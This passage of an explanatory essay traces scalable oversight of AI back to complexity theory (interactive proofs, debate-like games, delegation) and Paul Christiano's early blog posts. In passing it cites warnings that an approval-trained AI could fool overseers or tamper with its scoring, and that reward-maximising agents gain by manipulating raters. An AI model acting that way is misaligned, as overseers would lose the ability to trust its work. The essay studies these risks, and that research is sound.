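# The Origins of Scalable Oversight in Blog Writing, Complexity Theory and OpenAI Research

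## What scalable oversight means and what is disputed about its origin

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks that its overseer cannot fully evaluate, or lacks the resources to evaluate often. The overseer may be a person or a weaker AI system. People use the overseer's judgments either to train the supervised system or to decide whether to rely on its output.

Mathematics supplied a plain case on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 open problems. Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share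 of results with a complete certificate in Lean at 42 per cent. Lean is a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof, so no human referee needs to check the logic of these results. A person still has to confirm that the statement the computer verified is the one mathematicians had asked about, and as of 10 October nobody had done so.

For the rest, somebody has to read the paper. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, passed on a story from Melissa Lee of Monash University about a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it unintelligible and said that as a journal editor he would have sent it "straight into the bin". This is only one anecdote, but it shows the overseer's difficulty. Rejecting the paper is also risky, since it may be right and valuable. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*,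 had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in these papers could do all sorts of new things with them.

This example involves two difficulties, quantity and depth, and definitions of scalable oversight have stressed one or the other. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines the problem in terms of an objective that is too expensive to evaluate frequently. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) pairs this with a 2022 definition from Bowman and colleagues, which concerns systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The term now covers both difficulties. An overseer can fall behind because an agent acts faster than anyone can review or because the work lies outside the reviewer's expertise, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists both reasons.

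Asking the AI to explain itself does not remove the difficulty, because a plausible explanation need not describe how the model reached its answer, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. They cite a fact-checking experiment in which a language model's explanations made people faster but also led them to accept convincing but wrong answers. Researchers have therefore looked for procedures that give the overseer more help. In amplification, the overseer splits a question into subquestions and consults copies of an AI on them. In debate, two AI systems argue for their answers before a judge. According to *Comprehension Audits*, such methods have made progress in limited settings, but there is no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production. Companies do already use AI to supervise AI in a looser sense. *The 2026 Singapore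 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that human operators may struggle to understand and verify that supervision.

### How a verdict becomes training

Most proposals for scalable oversight assume that a system is trained by reinforcement learning, with the overseer's verdict turned into a number. The system tries actions, receives numerical rewards (the reward signal), and over many trials comes to favour actions that lead to the highest expected total reward. The reward is easy to produce in a board game because the rules determine who won, but no such rule exists for a summary, a business plan or a long proof, so someone has to supply the number.

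Training can require far more rewards than people have time to give, though. Developers therefore ask people to rate or compare a modest sample of outputs, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how those people would have judged outputs they never saw. Similarly, a teacher might mark 200 essays and give them to an assistant, who learns the teacher's habits from them and marks the next 20,000.

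The assistant extends the teacher's judgement without correcting it. If the teacher gave high marks to essays that merely sounded learned, the assistant will do the same, and pupils who want high marks will learn to write that way. In *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden and colleagues (2023) warn that a sufficiently advanced system trained on human approval could score higher by fooling people or tampering with the scoring process than by doing the work.

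### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, has precise terms for the gap between solving a problem and checking a solution. Theorists sort yes-or-no questions into classes by how the time or memory needed to answer them grows with the size of the input, n. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and theorists treat such procedures as feasible. Exponential growth is too fast to be feasible for large inputs. At n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

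A conference programme can illustrate all the complexity classes that matter here. Suppose there are 100 talks, many with several speakers, and no speaker can be in two places at once. A computer can check a finished timetable for clashes by comparing every pair of talks, which takes at most 4,950 comparisons. This problem belongs to P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

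If no timetable is given, the question becomes whether a clash-free one exists. There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to place the talks in ten time slots, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case. But if a working timetable is found, the same 4,950 comparisons can confirm it. The question is therefore in NP, the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.

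PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, suppose an organiser and a saboteur take turns scheduling talks, and we want to know whether the organiser can guarantee a programme without clashes whatever the saboteur does. A computer can play out every possible game one after another, reusing the same memory, so it needs little memory but perhaps an astronomical number of steps. A "yes" also has no obvious short proof, because a winning plan must include a reply to everything the saboteur might try.

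Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Theorists generally believe that the three classes differ. An overseer with limited time can settle a question in P without help. For a question in NP, the overseer can use an untrusted helper, because the overseer can check the helper's solution and reject a false one. For the hardest questions in PSPACE, even an honest helper seems to have no proof short enough for the overseer to check.

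### Effective altruism and AI

Much of the argument about where scalable oversight came from concerns effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement whose members try to do the most good by choosing large problems on which progress is feasible. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the movement began as a small community focused largely on malaria nets, deworming and kidney donation, and now steers tens of billions of dollars in grants. Transformer's own main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has close ties to the movement. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared the movement's work on AI safety, neglected tropical diseases and cultured meat.

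Effective altruism's move from bednets to AI follows from longtermism, the view held by many effective altruists that people in the far future matter as much as people now. On this view, anything that might end humanity outweighs most present harms, even if its probability is low, and some writers had been arguing since the early 2000s that advanced AI might do so. Most academics stayed away from the subject. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most of them regarded the people working on such risks as "very fringe". He and Andrew Critch had earlier given a more structural reason in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), where they observed that computer science had no culture of evaluating, in its publications, the harm that a new technology might do.

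It is hard to say who counts as an effective altruist. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the movement's forum, describes a very large number of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now call themselves only "people working on AI safety". "EA-adjacent" is the safer term for authors who were personally, financially or socially close to the movement, whatever they called themselves.

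### Three accounts of the origin

People argue about this ancestry because they draw conclusions from it. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, charged that the movement's ideology was driving the research agenda in AI. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, call the movement's ideas "foundational" to the field and argue that evaluating the field's claims requires understanding the culture behind them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a warning about monoculture from their ethnography. These claims concern AI safety as a whole, and there are three accounts of how far they apply to scalable oversight, which is a narrower and more technical subject.

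On one account, EA-adjacent writers had the ideas and academic papers only gave them academic form. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, come closest to stating it. They trace AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who founded an early AI safety research institute. In their telling, *Concrete Problems* "operationalized" those concerns, and scalable oversight corresponds to the challenge of supervising a superintelligence. This historical sketch takes up a few paragraphs. The rest of the paper studies 6,442 conference papers and finds that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics. Because those papers date from 2020 to 2025 and the study excludes preprints, it cannot show who took ideas from whom before 2018. If the account is right, the early blog posts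 should already contain the working mechanism of each method, and the papers should add little beyond notation and experiments.

The opposite account credits academic theory with the substance of scalable oversight and the blog writers with, at most, choosing where to apply it. Zhang and colleagues set up the problem in a way that doesn't require a blog post. They start from the theory of interactive proofs, which they credit to 1989 work by Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors. The theory has a powerful prover and a limited verifier, and they make a language model the prover and a person the verifier. They make no historical claim, and their paper shows only that this derivation is possible in 2026, in a paper that cites the 2018 work on amplification and debate. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) suggests other academic ancestors, tracing the history of AI safety and AI ethics to technology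 ethics, science and technology studies, and safety engineering. If this account is right, the older papers should contain the mechanism, and the blog posts should either draw on those papers or be less developed than they are.

A third possibility is that blogging and academic research were not separate sources, because the same people did both. Paul Christiano is the obvious example. He wrote many of the early posts and co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. Introducing him on the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan mentioned a doctorate in learning theory, a position leading language-model alignment at OpenAI, and a role as technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Testing this account means checking whether Christiano is typical and whether the posts themselves use academic theory. Even if the account is right, either of the other two could also be true. A theorist who keeps a blog may have taken an idea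 from a theorem or from a conversation with other bloggers, and a CV does not show which. The answer may also differ for the worry, the name and the methods.

### What would count as evidence

The simplest evidence of an idea's origin is who wrote it down first. This is often easy to establish because posts and papers carry dates, but it favors vague statements. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that the dominance of the machine comes nearer as machines grow more efficient, but the warning includes no method for supervising them.

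An account of priority must therefore also cover the technical content that each later version added. In the conference timetable example, "spot-check a few entries" is sensible informal advice. Zhang and colleagues add that if a schedule has J requirements and breaks at least one, a single random check finds a fault with probability at least 1/J. Suppose there are 1,000 requirements. If a tenth of them fail, 30 independent random checks miss every fault only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰). If just one fails, the same 30 checks miss it about 97 per cent of the time. This small addition matters more than a change of vocabulary because it shows that spot checks work when errors are widespread but rarely catch a lone error, even when that error is enough to spoil the whole schedule.

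Independent discovery is harder to establish. If people with no contact with writers close to effective altruism arrived at the same idea, then it probably follows from the problem itself, and the movement was only early to it. But similar ideas don't prove independence, because the later author may have read the earlier one. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He wrote this decades before effective altruism existed, so the worry did not start with the movement. However, Burden and colleagues credit such speculations with a profound influence on later thinkers, which makes this a case of inheritance rather than independent discovery. To show independence, one would need authors with separate citations and acquaintances who arrived at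 the same method as well as the same fear.

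## Proofs and games in complexity theory before 2012

Between 1976 and 2011, complexity theorists found several ways for a weak checker to get reliable answers from powerful but untrusted parties. They were studying logic, games, cryptography and outsourced computing, not AI supervision. Any mechanism in their papers predates the blog posts of the following decade, though a blogger might have rediscovered it.

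### Alternation

Alternation treats a computation as a contest between a player who wants the answer "yes" and a player who wants "no". Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer set out the full theory in *Alternation* in 1981, after preliminary versions in 1976.

They began with the nondeterministic machine, an imaginary computer that may have several possible next steps at each point. It accepts its input if at least one sequence of steps ends in acceptance. For the timetable problem, each step might place one talk, and the machine accepts if some series of placements avoids every clash. This is another way to describe NP. An alternating machine also has branching points where every possible next step must lead to acceptance. When the two kinds of branching point alternate, the machine accepts if there is a move such that for every reply there is a further move, and so on until acceptance. This is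 the same as the first player having a winning strategy in a game like the one between the organiser and the saboteur.

Chandra and colleagues also describe the machine as a family of processes. A process that reaches a branching point spawns one offspring for each possible next step and waits for their answers. At some branching points it accepts if any offspring accepted, and at others only if all of them did. It then passes that single answer to its parent. Processes communicate only with their parents and offspring. The same definition therefore covers both a game between opponents and a tree of delegated subquestions, and recursion to polynomial depth has the same power as a game with polynomially many moves. Of the AI proposals of 2018, debate corresponds to the game and amplification to the tree.

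That power is exactly PSPACE. Half of the proof uses the method from the timetable game, in which a computer needs to store only the current position and its address in the tree of moves. A game of 100 moves with two options per move has about 10³⁰ possible endings, but an address takes only 100 binary digits.

The other half starts from a computation that uses little memory but may run for exponentially many steps. A short string can record its complete state at any moment. To check a claim that the computation gets from its starting state to an accepting state within a given number of steps, the alternating machine guesses the state halfway through, then requires both halves to be correct. It splits each half in the same way until only single steps remain, which it can check directly. A computation of about a trillion steps (2⁴⁰) takes 40 rounds of halving.

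In the game version, a proponent names the computation's halfway state and an opponent chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this on the chosen half until a single step remains. If the original claim is false, at least one half must be false whatever state the proponent names, so a good opponent can always choose a false half and end at a false step. If the claim is true, the proponent can name the true states, and every step the opponent can reach is correct. A judge who can check only one step can therefore settle a dispute about a computation far too long for anyone to read.

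The judge doesn't need to trust either player or toss any coins. But the theorem guarantees who wins only if both players play perfectly. To do that, the proponent has to know what the computation looks like halfway through, which may take exponential work to find out, and the opponent has to know which half is false.

### Interactive proofs

In the mid-1980s two groups independently studied a checker who faces one untrusted party, without help from an opponent of that party. The checker can instead ask unpredictable questions. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, a 1985 conference abstract by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, described proofs that are "probabilistic in nature" and whose recipient must actively ask questions.

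The formal definition appears in the journal version, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. An interactive proof has a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier that must finish in polynomial time. They exchange messages, and then the verifier accepts or rejects. Theorists now call the two conditions on such a protocol completeness and soundness:

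- **Completeness:** if the claim is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with high probability.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, the verifier accepts only with very low probability, whatever the prover does.

Goldwasser and colleagues required an error that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n, while later papers require only that the verifier accept true claims with probability above 2/3 and false ones with probability below 1/3. The exact probabilities matter little, because repeating a protocol that meets the weaker requirement and taking the majority verdict gives one that meets the stronger. After 1,001 repetitions, the chance that the majority is wrong is below 10⁻²³, and the verifier has to trust only that its own coin flips are random.

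Their opening example concerns numbers that are not squares. Modulo 7, where 7 counts as 0 and 8 as 1, the squares of the numbers 1 to 6 are always 1, 2 or 4. Suppose a prover claims that 3 is not a square. The verifier secretly picks a random number z from 1 to 6 and tosses a coin, then sends z² on heads and 3z² on tails. The tails messages are always 3, 5 or 6, so a prover who can recognise squares can tell every time how the coin landed. If the prover instead claims that 2 is not a square, which is false, the verifier sends 2z² on tails. That is also 1, 2 or 4, and each value is equally likely on heads and on tails, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing 20 tosses in a row is about one in a million.

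Anyone can list the squares modulo 7, but in 1989 there was no known fast way to tell whether a number was a square modulo a very large number whose factors the verifier did not know. The claim did have an ordinary NP proof, since the prover could reveal the factors, but that would give away far more than the verifier had asked. The paper was mainly about how much a proof gives away. Its chief motive was cryptography, where one party often has to convince another of a fact without disclosing the secret behind it.

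Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson soon applied the same technique to the claim that no relabeling of points makes two networks identical, which has no known NP proof. The verifier picks one of the networks at random, randomly relabels its points, and asks the prover which network it picked.

László Babai independently reached a similar definition for a different purpose. In his version, a reasonable but impatient King Arthur questions the wizard Merlin, who sees every coin that Arthur tosses. The test for squares would not work with public coins, but Goldwasser and Sipser proved that any claim with a private-coin proof also has a public-coin one.

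An interactive proof resembles an alternating game in that two parties exchange messages, but its second party is weak and picks replies at random, whereas the game's second party is as clever as the first and picks the most damaging reply. Random replies seem a poor substitute for well-chosen ones. Suppose a prover hides one false step in a computation of 2⁴⁰ steps, and the verifier chooses at random which half to examine in each round. The verifier has to choose correctly 40 times in a row, so it finds the false step about once in a trillion attempts.

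### From e-mail to IP = PSPACE

Theorists generally thought that IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs, was not much larger than NP, according to *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992). In particular, they doubted that a prover could convince a verifier that a problem has no solution, for example that every possible timetable has a clash.

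Three results overturned the belief within a month, and Babai recorded their dates in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*. On 27 November 1989, Noam Nisan announced by e-mail an interactive proof with several provers for the permanent, a function of a matrix that is at least as hard to compute as the number of solutions to an NP problem. On 13 December, Nisan and three Chicago researchers, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow and Howard Karloff, announced a proof with a single prover. Adi Shamir extended the method to all of PSPACE on 26 December. The journal papers came out in 1992, so complexity theorists were circulating important ideas informally, years ahead of formal publication, before AI bloggers did the same.

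The new technique made a single error easy to detect by turning logic into algebra. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not a" becomes 1 − a, and "a and b" becomes ab. A logical formula then becomes a polynomial, and counting the formula's solutions means adding up the polynomial's values over all combinations of 0 and 1. Two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree at no more than d points, so a prover who misstates a polynomial gets its value wrong almost everywhere, and checking one random point will usually expose the error.

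### The sum-check protocol with numbers

The resulting procedure is now called the sum-check protocol. For example, the prover might claim that the values of g(x, y) = x + 2xy, again modulo 7, add up to 4 over all four combinations of 0 and 1. This is true, since g(0,0) and g(0,1) are 0, g(1,0) is 1 and g(1,1) is 3. A verifier could easily add four numbers, but with 100 variables there would be about 10³⁰ of them. With the protocol, the verifier needs to evaluate g only once.

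In the first round, the prover adds up the two possibilities for y and leaves x open. This gives g(x,0) + g(x,1) = x + 3x, so an honest prover sends 4x. The verifier checks that the values of 4x at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total of 4, which they do. It then draws a random number from 0 to 6. If it draws 3, the prover now has to defend the claim that g(3,0) + g(3,1) = 5, because 4 × 3 = 12, which is 5 modulo 7.

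In the second round, the prover sends g(3, y), which is 3 + 6y. Its values at 0 and 1 are 3 and 9, which add up to 12, or 5 modulo 7, as required. The verifier draws again and gets 2, where the prover's polynomial equals 15, or 1 modulo 7. Finally, the verifier computes g(3, 2) from the formula, finds the same value, 3 + 12 = 15, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 5. The true polynomial, 4x, would fail the first check, so the prover has to send something else, such as 5x, which passes because 0 + 5 = 5. But 5x and 4x are equal only at x = 0, so the prover's next claim will be false unless the verifier draws 0. If the verifier draws 3, then 5x gives 15, which is 1 modulo 7, while the true value is 5. The prover must now defend the false claim that g(3,0) + g(3,1) = 1, so it needs another false polynomial. It might send 3 + 2y, which again agrees with the true polynomial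 only at 0. If the verifier then draws 2, this polynomial gives 7, which is 0 modulo 7, but g(3,2) is 1, so the verifier rejects.

Over the two rounds, the cheating prover's best chance of success is 13/49, or about 27 per cent. It is this high only because 7 is so small, and with a prime near one billion it drops to about two in a billion. For a formula of length n with k variables and random draws from N numbers, Babai gives a bound of nk/N. If the formula has length 1,000 and 100 variables, and the prime is just above 2¹⁰⁰, the prover's chance is below 10⁻²⁴, and the verifier handles only 100 short polynomials.

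### What Shamir added, and what the prover has to know

Sum-check handles counting, but PSPACE also contains games, in which "there is" and "for every" alternate. *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) extended the method to these games. "There is" becomes a sum of the values at 0 and 1, and "for every" becomes their product, so the final number is zero exactly when the statement is false. Each product can double the degree of the polynomial, and after 100 doublings the prover could not write its message down. Shamir renamed the variables along the way so that none of them passes through more than two products, which keeps the degree proportional to the length of the formula.

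Researchers already knew the converse, that PSPACE contains every problem with an interactive proof, because a computer with polynomial memory can calculate the best possible prover's chance of success by going through the tree of messages. The two classes are therefore equal. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Lecture 14*, call the result surprising because it gives a verifier who asks random questions the same power as a clever opponent in an alternating game.

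This power requires an honest prover that can do very hard computations. Even to prove the simple claim that a formula has no solution, the prover has to answer counting questions that are thought to be much harder. Lund and colleagues left open whether a weaker prover would suffice. Alternation has the same drawback, since its proponent may have to know the middle of an exponentially long computation.

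In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that answers queries but whose workings nobody can inspect. A theorem relativizes if it stays true whatever oracle all the parties are given. In 1988 Fortnow and Sipser constructed an oracle with which interactive proofs fail for some claims that no solution exists. Lund and colleagues later proved that such claims do have interactive proofs when there is no oracle, so their theorem does not relativize. They believed it was the first result to go against a published oracle in this way.

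The small example shows why. The last check requires the value of g(3,2), even though x and y originally stood for true and false. The formula has a value at 3 because arithmetic works there too, but a black box that answers yes-or-no questions has no answer when a truth value is replaced by 3. The halving game avoids this problem because, if the disputed step is a single query to the black box, the judge can make that query. The difference matters when human judgement serves as the black box. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE is false when computations have access to such a box.

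### Two provers, as partners or as opponents

Questioning two provers gives the verifier still more power, provided they cannot talk to each other. Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced this model in 1988. It resembles questioning two suspects in separate rooms. Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that the model covers exactly NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and that a computer can check in exponential time.

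The verifier in their protocol puts almost all of its questions to one prover, then picks one of those questions at random and puts it to the other. If the answers differ, the provers lose. A lone prover could adapt each answer to the conversation so far, but the second prover hears only one question, so the pair can safely answer only from a table that they fixed beforehand. That table can hold an exponentially long proof, and the verifier samples a few entries. Here too, sampling would miss a single error, so the table has to hold the proof in an algebraic form in which errors spread, and the verifier runs a separate test for that form. A single run may catch cheating only rarely, so the verifier runs the protocol many times.

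Other theorists studied provers who, unlike these two, want opposite verdicts, as the two sides in a court do. In 1988, before anyone knew that IP equals PSPACE, Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz showed that a verifier can decide any problem in PSPACE without tossing coins if it receives messages from a truthful source and a corrupting one, even without knowing which is which. In 1993, Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor described "probabilistically checkable debate systems", in which one player argues that the answer is yes, the other argues that it is no, and the verifier reads only a constant number of bits of their exchange. These systems can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. The word "debate", a contest over a yes-or-no claim and a judge who reads very little were therefore all in the complexity literature 25 years before *AI safety via debate* (2018).

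Feige and Kilian returned to competing provers in 1997. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the two provers have unlimited power, and their competition lets a polynomial-time verifier decide PSPACE problems in fewer rounds than a standard interactive proof needs. But the protocols use algebra, so they have the same difficulty with black boxes as sum-check. Competition alone therefore does not make a protocol suitable for questions that depend on human judgement.

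### The separations that nobody has proved

IP = PSPACE establishes how much a verifier can do with help, but not whether it needs the help. Nobody has proved that P and PSPACE are different. If they were equal, a polynomial-time verifier could answer all of these questions without provers or opponents.

The question has been in the news because AI systems proved an extraordinary number of results in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, though they did not resolve P versus NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, posted on the blog Computational Complexity on 3 December 2026, Lance Fortnow, who co-wrote the 1989 protocol for the permanent, said he believed that P and NP are different but saw no good approach to proving it. Proving that P differs from PSPACE should be easier, because it would follow from a proof that P differs from NP, and it could be true even if P equalled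 NP. But no one has proved that either P or NP differs from PSPACE.

The closest result is a computer-checked proof from Anthropic that no polynomial-size circuit can compute the permanent using only addition and multiplication. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* explained the proof on 24 November 2026. Ordinary computers can also perform other operations, which may give them shortcuts, so it remains unknown whether they can compute the permanent in polynomial time. There is therefore still no proof that the verifier of 1989 needed its prover.

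Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, judged that none of the results OpenAI published that October brought P versus NP any closer to a solution, including one showing that randomness adds no power to computations with logarithmic memory. An algorithm from the same month refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a standard NP problem requires exponential time. But an algorithm can be faster than exponential time and still far slower than polynomial time, and Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) still counted P versus NP as unsolved in November. It is hard to say how long it will remain so. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was astonished by OpenAI's proof of a new lower bound on the time that matrix multiplication takes, a kind of result he had never expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

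The case that provers add power is slightly stronger with two provers, because P is provably smaller than NEXP. But the verifier also tosses coins, and in 1990 Babai described it as a long-standing open question whether a polynomial-time machine with coins could solve everything in NEXP by itself. Separations are easier to prove when machines can query a black box, called an oracle. Fortnow reported that two papers from 2026 together gave the first oracle that separates problems with one-prover proofs from those with multi-prover proofs. He had raised the question of whether such an oracle exists in his 1989 doctoral thesis.

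### Checking programs and servers

These methods also have a more modest use that doesn't depend on any unproved separation between complexity classes. They can help a verifier who could do a computation in principle but lacks the time, and the prover then needs only a faster computer rather than superhuman powers. *Concrete Problems* later described the verifier's difficulty as an objective that takes too many resources to evaluate frequently.

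An early version was program checking, which Blum and Kannan introduced in 1989. Suppose a user has a complicated program meant to compute the permanent of a matrix. Lund and colleagues observed that the honest prover in their protocol only has to state the permanents of various matrices, so the program itself can serve as the prover. The user runs the verifier and learns, with a very small chance of error, either that the program's answer for a given matrix is correct or that the program makes a mistake somewhere.

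The user can even repair a program that is usually right. To find the permanent of an n × n matrix A, the user picks a random matrix B and runs the program on A + B, A + 2B, and so on up to A + (n + 1)B. Each of these looks like a random matrix, so a program that errs on few matrices will probably get them all right. The permanent of A + tB is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, so the n + 1 answers determine it, and its value at t = 0 is the permanent of A. For n = 100 and a program that is wrong on one matrix in 10,000, all 101 answers are correct about 99 per cent of the time, and a majority vote over several attempts removes most of the remaining risk. Babai credits the method to Lipton and notes that it helped guide Nisan to his proof for the permanent. Work on checking untrusted software and work on IP = PSPACE thus influenced each other.

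Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum developed delegation into a general theory in 2008, in a paper subtitled "interactive proofs for muggles". Muggles are the people without magic in the Harry Potter books, and here they stand for provers without Merlin's unlimited computing power. The protocol represents a computation as a layered circuit. The server states the output, and a version of sum-check reduces a claim about each layer to a claim about the layer beneath it, until the only remaining claim concerns the input, which the client already has. The server's work is polynomial in the size of the circuit, while the client's grows mainly with the length of the input and the number of layers. Delegation therefore saves the client a lot of work on computations that split into many parallel parts, but little on those that are one long chain of steps. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via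 Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "doubly-efficient" for proofs like these, in which the prover is efficient as well as the verifier.

Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum proposed refereed delegation in 2011 as a way to check long computations. The client gives the same job to two servers and accepts the answer if they agree. If they disagree, the client asks both for a short cryptographic fingerprint of the machine's state halfway through. If the fingerprints match, the dispute lies in the second half; otherwise it lies in the first. Repeating this about 40 times narrows a dispute over a trillion steps to a single step, which the client carries out itself. The client doesn't need to know which server is honest. It gets the right answer as long as at least one of them is and nobody can forge the fingerprints.

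This is very close to the halving game from *Alternation*, except that an ordinary computer can play the honest side by running the program and recording its states. The method requires the client and both servers to agree in advance on the exact program, because otherwise two honest servers could give different answers. Nobody knows how to write such a program for a question like whether a summary is fair.

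## Blog posts on supervising agents smarter than their overseer, 2012 to 2016

Paul Christiano was publishing theoretical computer science while he was writing his early posts on AI. His *Publications* page lists a best-paper prize in 2011 at STOC, a leading theory conference, a 2012 paper on quantum money with Scott Aaronson, and a best-student-paper prize at STOC in 2014. The posts appeared first on his blog Ordinary Ideas and later on another, AI Control. He used "AI control" to mean the problem of getting AI systems to do what we want, whereas researchers now use the phrase for containing models they do not trust.

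The posts listed in the index *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, on the online encyclopedia Arbital, very probably predate *Concrete Problems*, which came out in June 2016. Christiano last updated the index on 2 February that year. It lists 41 posts and mentions a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Readers who rely on copies of the posts might date them after the papers of 2016 and 2018, because the Arbital copies are undated and Christiano republished several posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, in November 2018.

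### An imagined person with unlimited time

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (21 April 2012), Christiano tried to write down a goal that a very powerful AI could pursue without disaster. "Indirect normativity", Nick Bostrom's term, means specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions (*Indirect normativity*, Effective Altruism Forum wiki).

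Christiano's version starts with a real person in a closed room. Researchers record everything that goes in and everything the person sends out, then take the simplest model of the person that fits the record. The AI's goal is whatever the modelled person would choose after an enormous amount of reflection, with a computer to help. Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, but he did not think it solved the problem.

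The post's question came from Bostrom, and the wiki lists the post next to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The post also uses a standard idea from learning theory, choosing the simplest model that fits the data. It doesn't include scalable oversight, because the imagined person has unlimited time and nobody supervises the AI while it works.

### The steering problem

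By 2014 Christiano was asking a more practical question, which he called the steering problem. Suppose programmers had components that matched a person's abilities to predict, plan and learn. Could they use them to build a program as useful as that person would be if the person really wanted to help? In the forum post that announced *The steering problem*, he complained that work on AI safety tended to start from a vague question and move quickly to a narrow, precise one, which left most of the opportunity for error in the step between them. He wanted to state the large question precisely, partly because that would be a better starting point for engaging other researchers.

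*The Steering Problem*, a 2018 abridgement of Christiano's 2014 document, illustrates the difficulty with an AI that has to run an academic conference. The organisers could try to specify what makes a conference good, but their requirements are too varied to write down. They could have the AI imitate successful organisers, but then it could never outperform them. If they told it to maximise their satisfaction, a thorough evaluation would add greatly to the cost of the conference, and a superficial one would produce a conference that was good only on superficial measures. This is already the problem of an objective that is too expensive to evaluate often. Elsewhere in the document, Christiano describes decisions that people cannot easily supervise because they are too fast, complex or numerous.

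He used ideas from computer science to make the problem precise. He treated each ability as a black box with a guaranteed level of performance. One box answers yes-or-no questions with a probability and is never predictably worse than a particular person, Hugh. Another learns from labelled examples, and a third acts in an environment to earn rewards. He then defined "as useful as Hugh" by considering projects that consult Hugh, or many copies of Hugh, to achieve some aim. A program is at least as useful as Hugh for that aim if people can convert every such project into one that uses the program instead, without making it much slower or more expensive or adding significant side effects.

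Complexity theorists call this kind of argument a reduction. They show that one problem is no harder than another by turning any method for solving the second into a method for solving the first. For example, if someone could quickly rewrite every Sudoku puzzle as a timetabling problem, a good timetabling program would also solve Sudoku. Christiano made the same kind of argument about usefulness, although nobody had defined usefulness in a way that allowed a proof.

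Christiano also considered a box that can run any algorithm in a single step. Such a box would make every problem in PSPACE trivial, but he could not immediately see how to solve the steering problem with it, because more computing power does not help a programmer who cannot say what the program should compute.

The definition has a gap, which he acknowledged in the announcement. It takes the abilities as given, but the process that produces them might also introduce goals that nobody intended.

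### Agents that act on predicted approval

Christiano posted *Approval directed agents* on 1 December 2014. In it he proposed an agent called Arthur, with an overseer called Hugh. Arthur predicts how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Most writers on AI safety assumed instead that an advanced AI would pursue a goal, and asked how to make that goal agreeable to people.

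Hugh seldom has to rate anything because Arthur predicts what Hugh would say, so one person can oversee many such agents. The arrangement also removes a reason to manipulate the overseer. An agent that tries to maximise its future rewards can gain by influencing whoever will enter them. Arthur compares actions only by the ratings it expects for them, so it would gain nothing by changing Hugh's later judgments.

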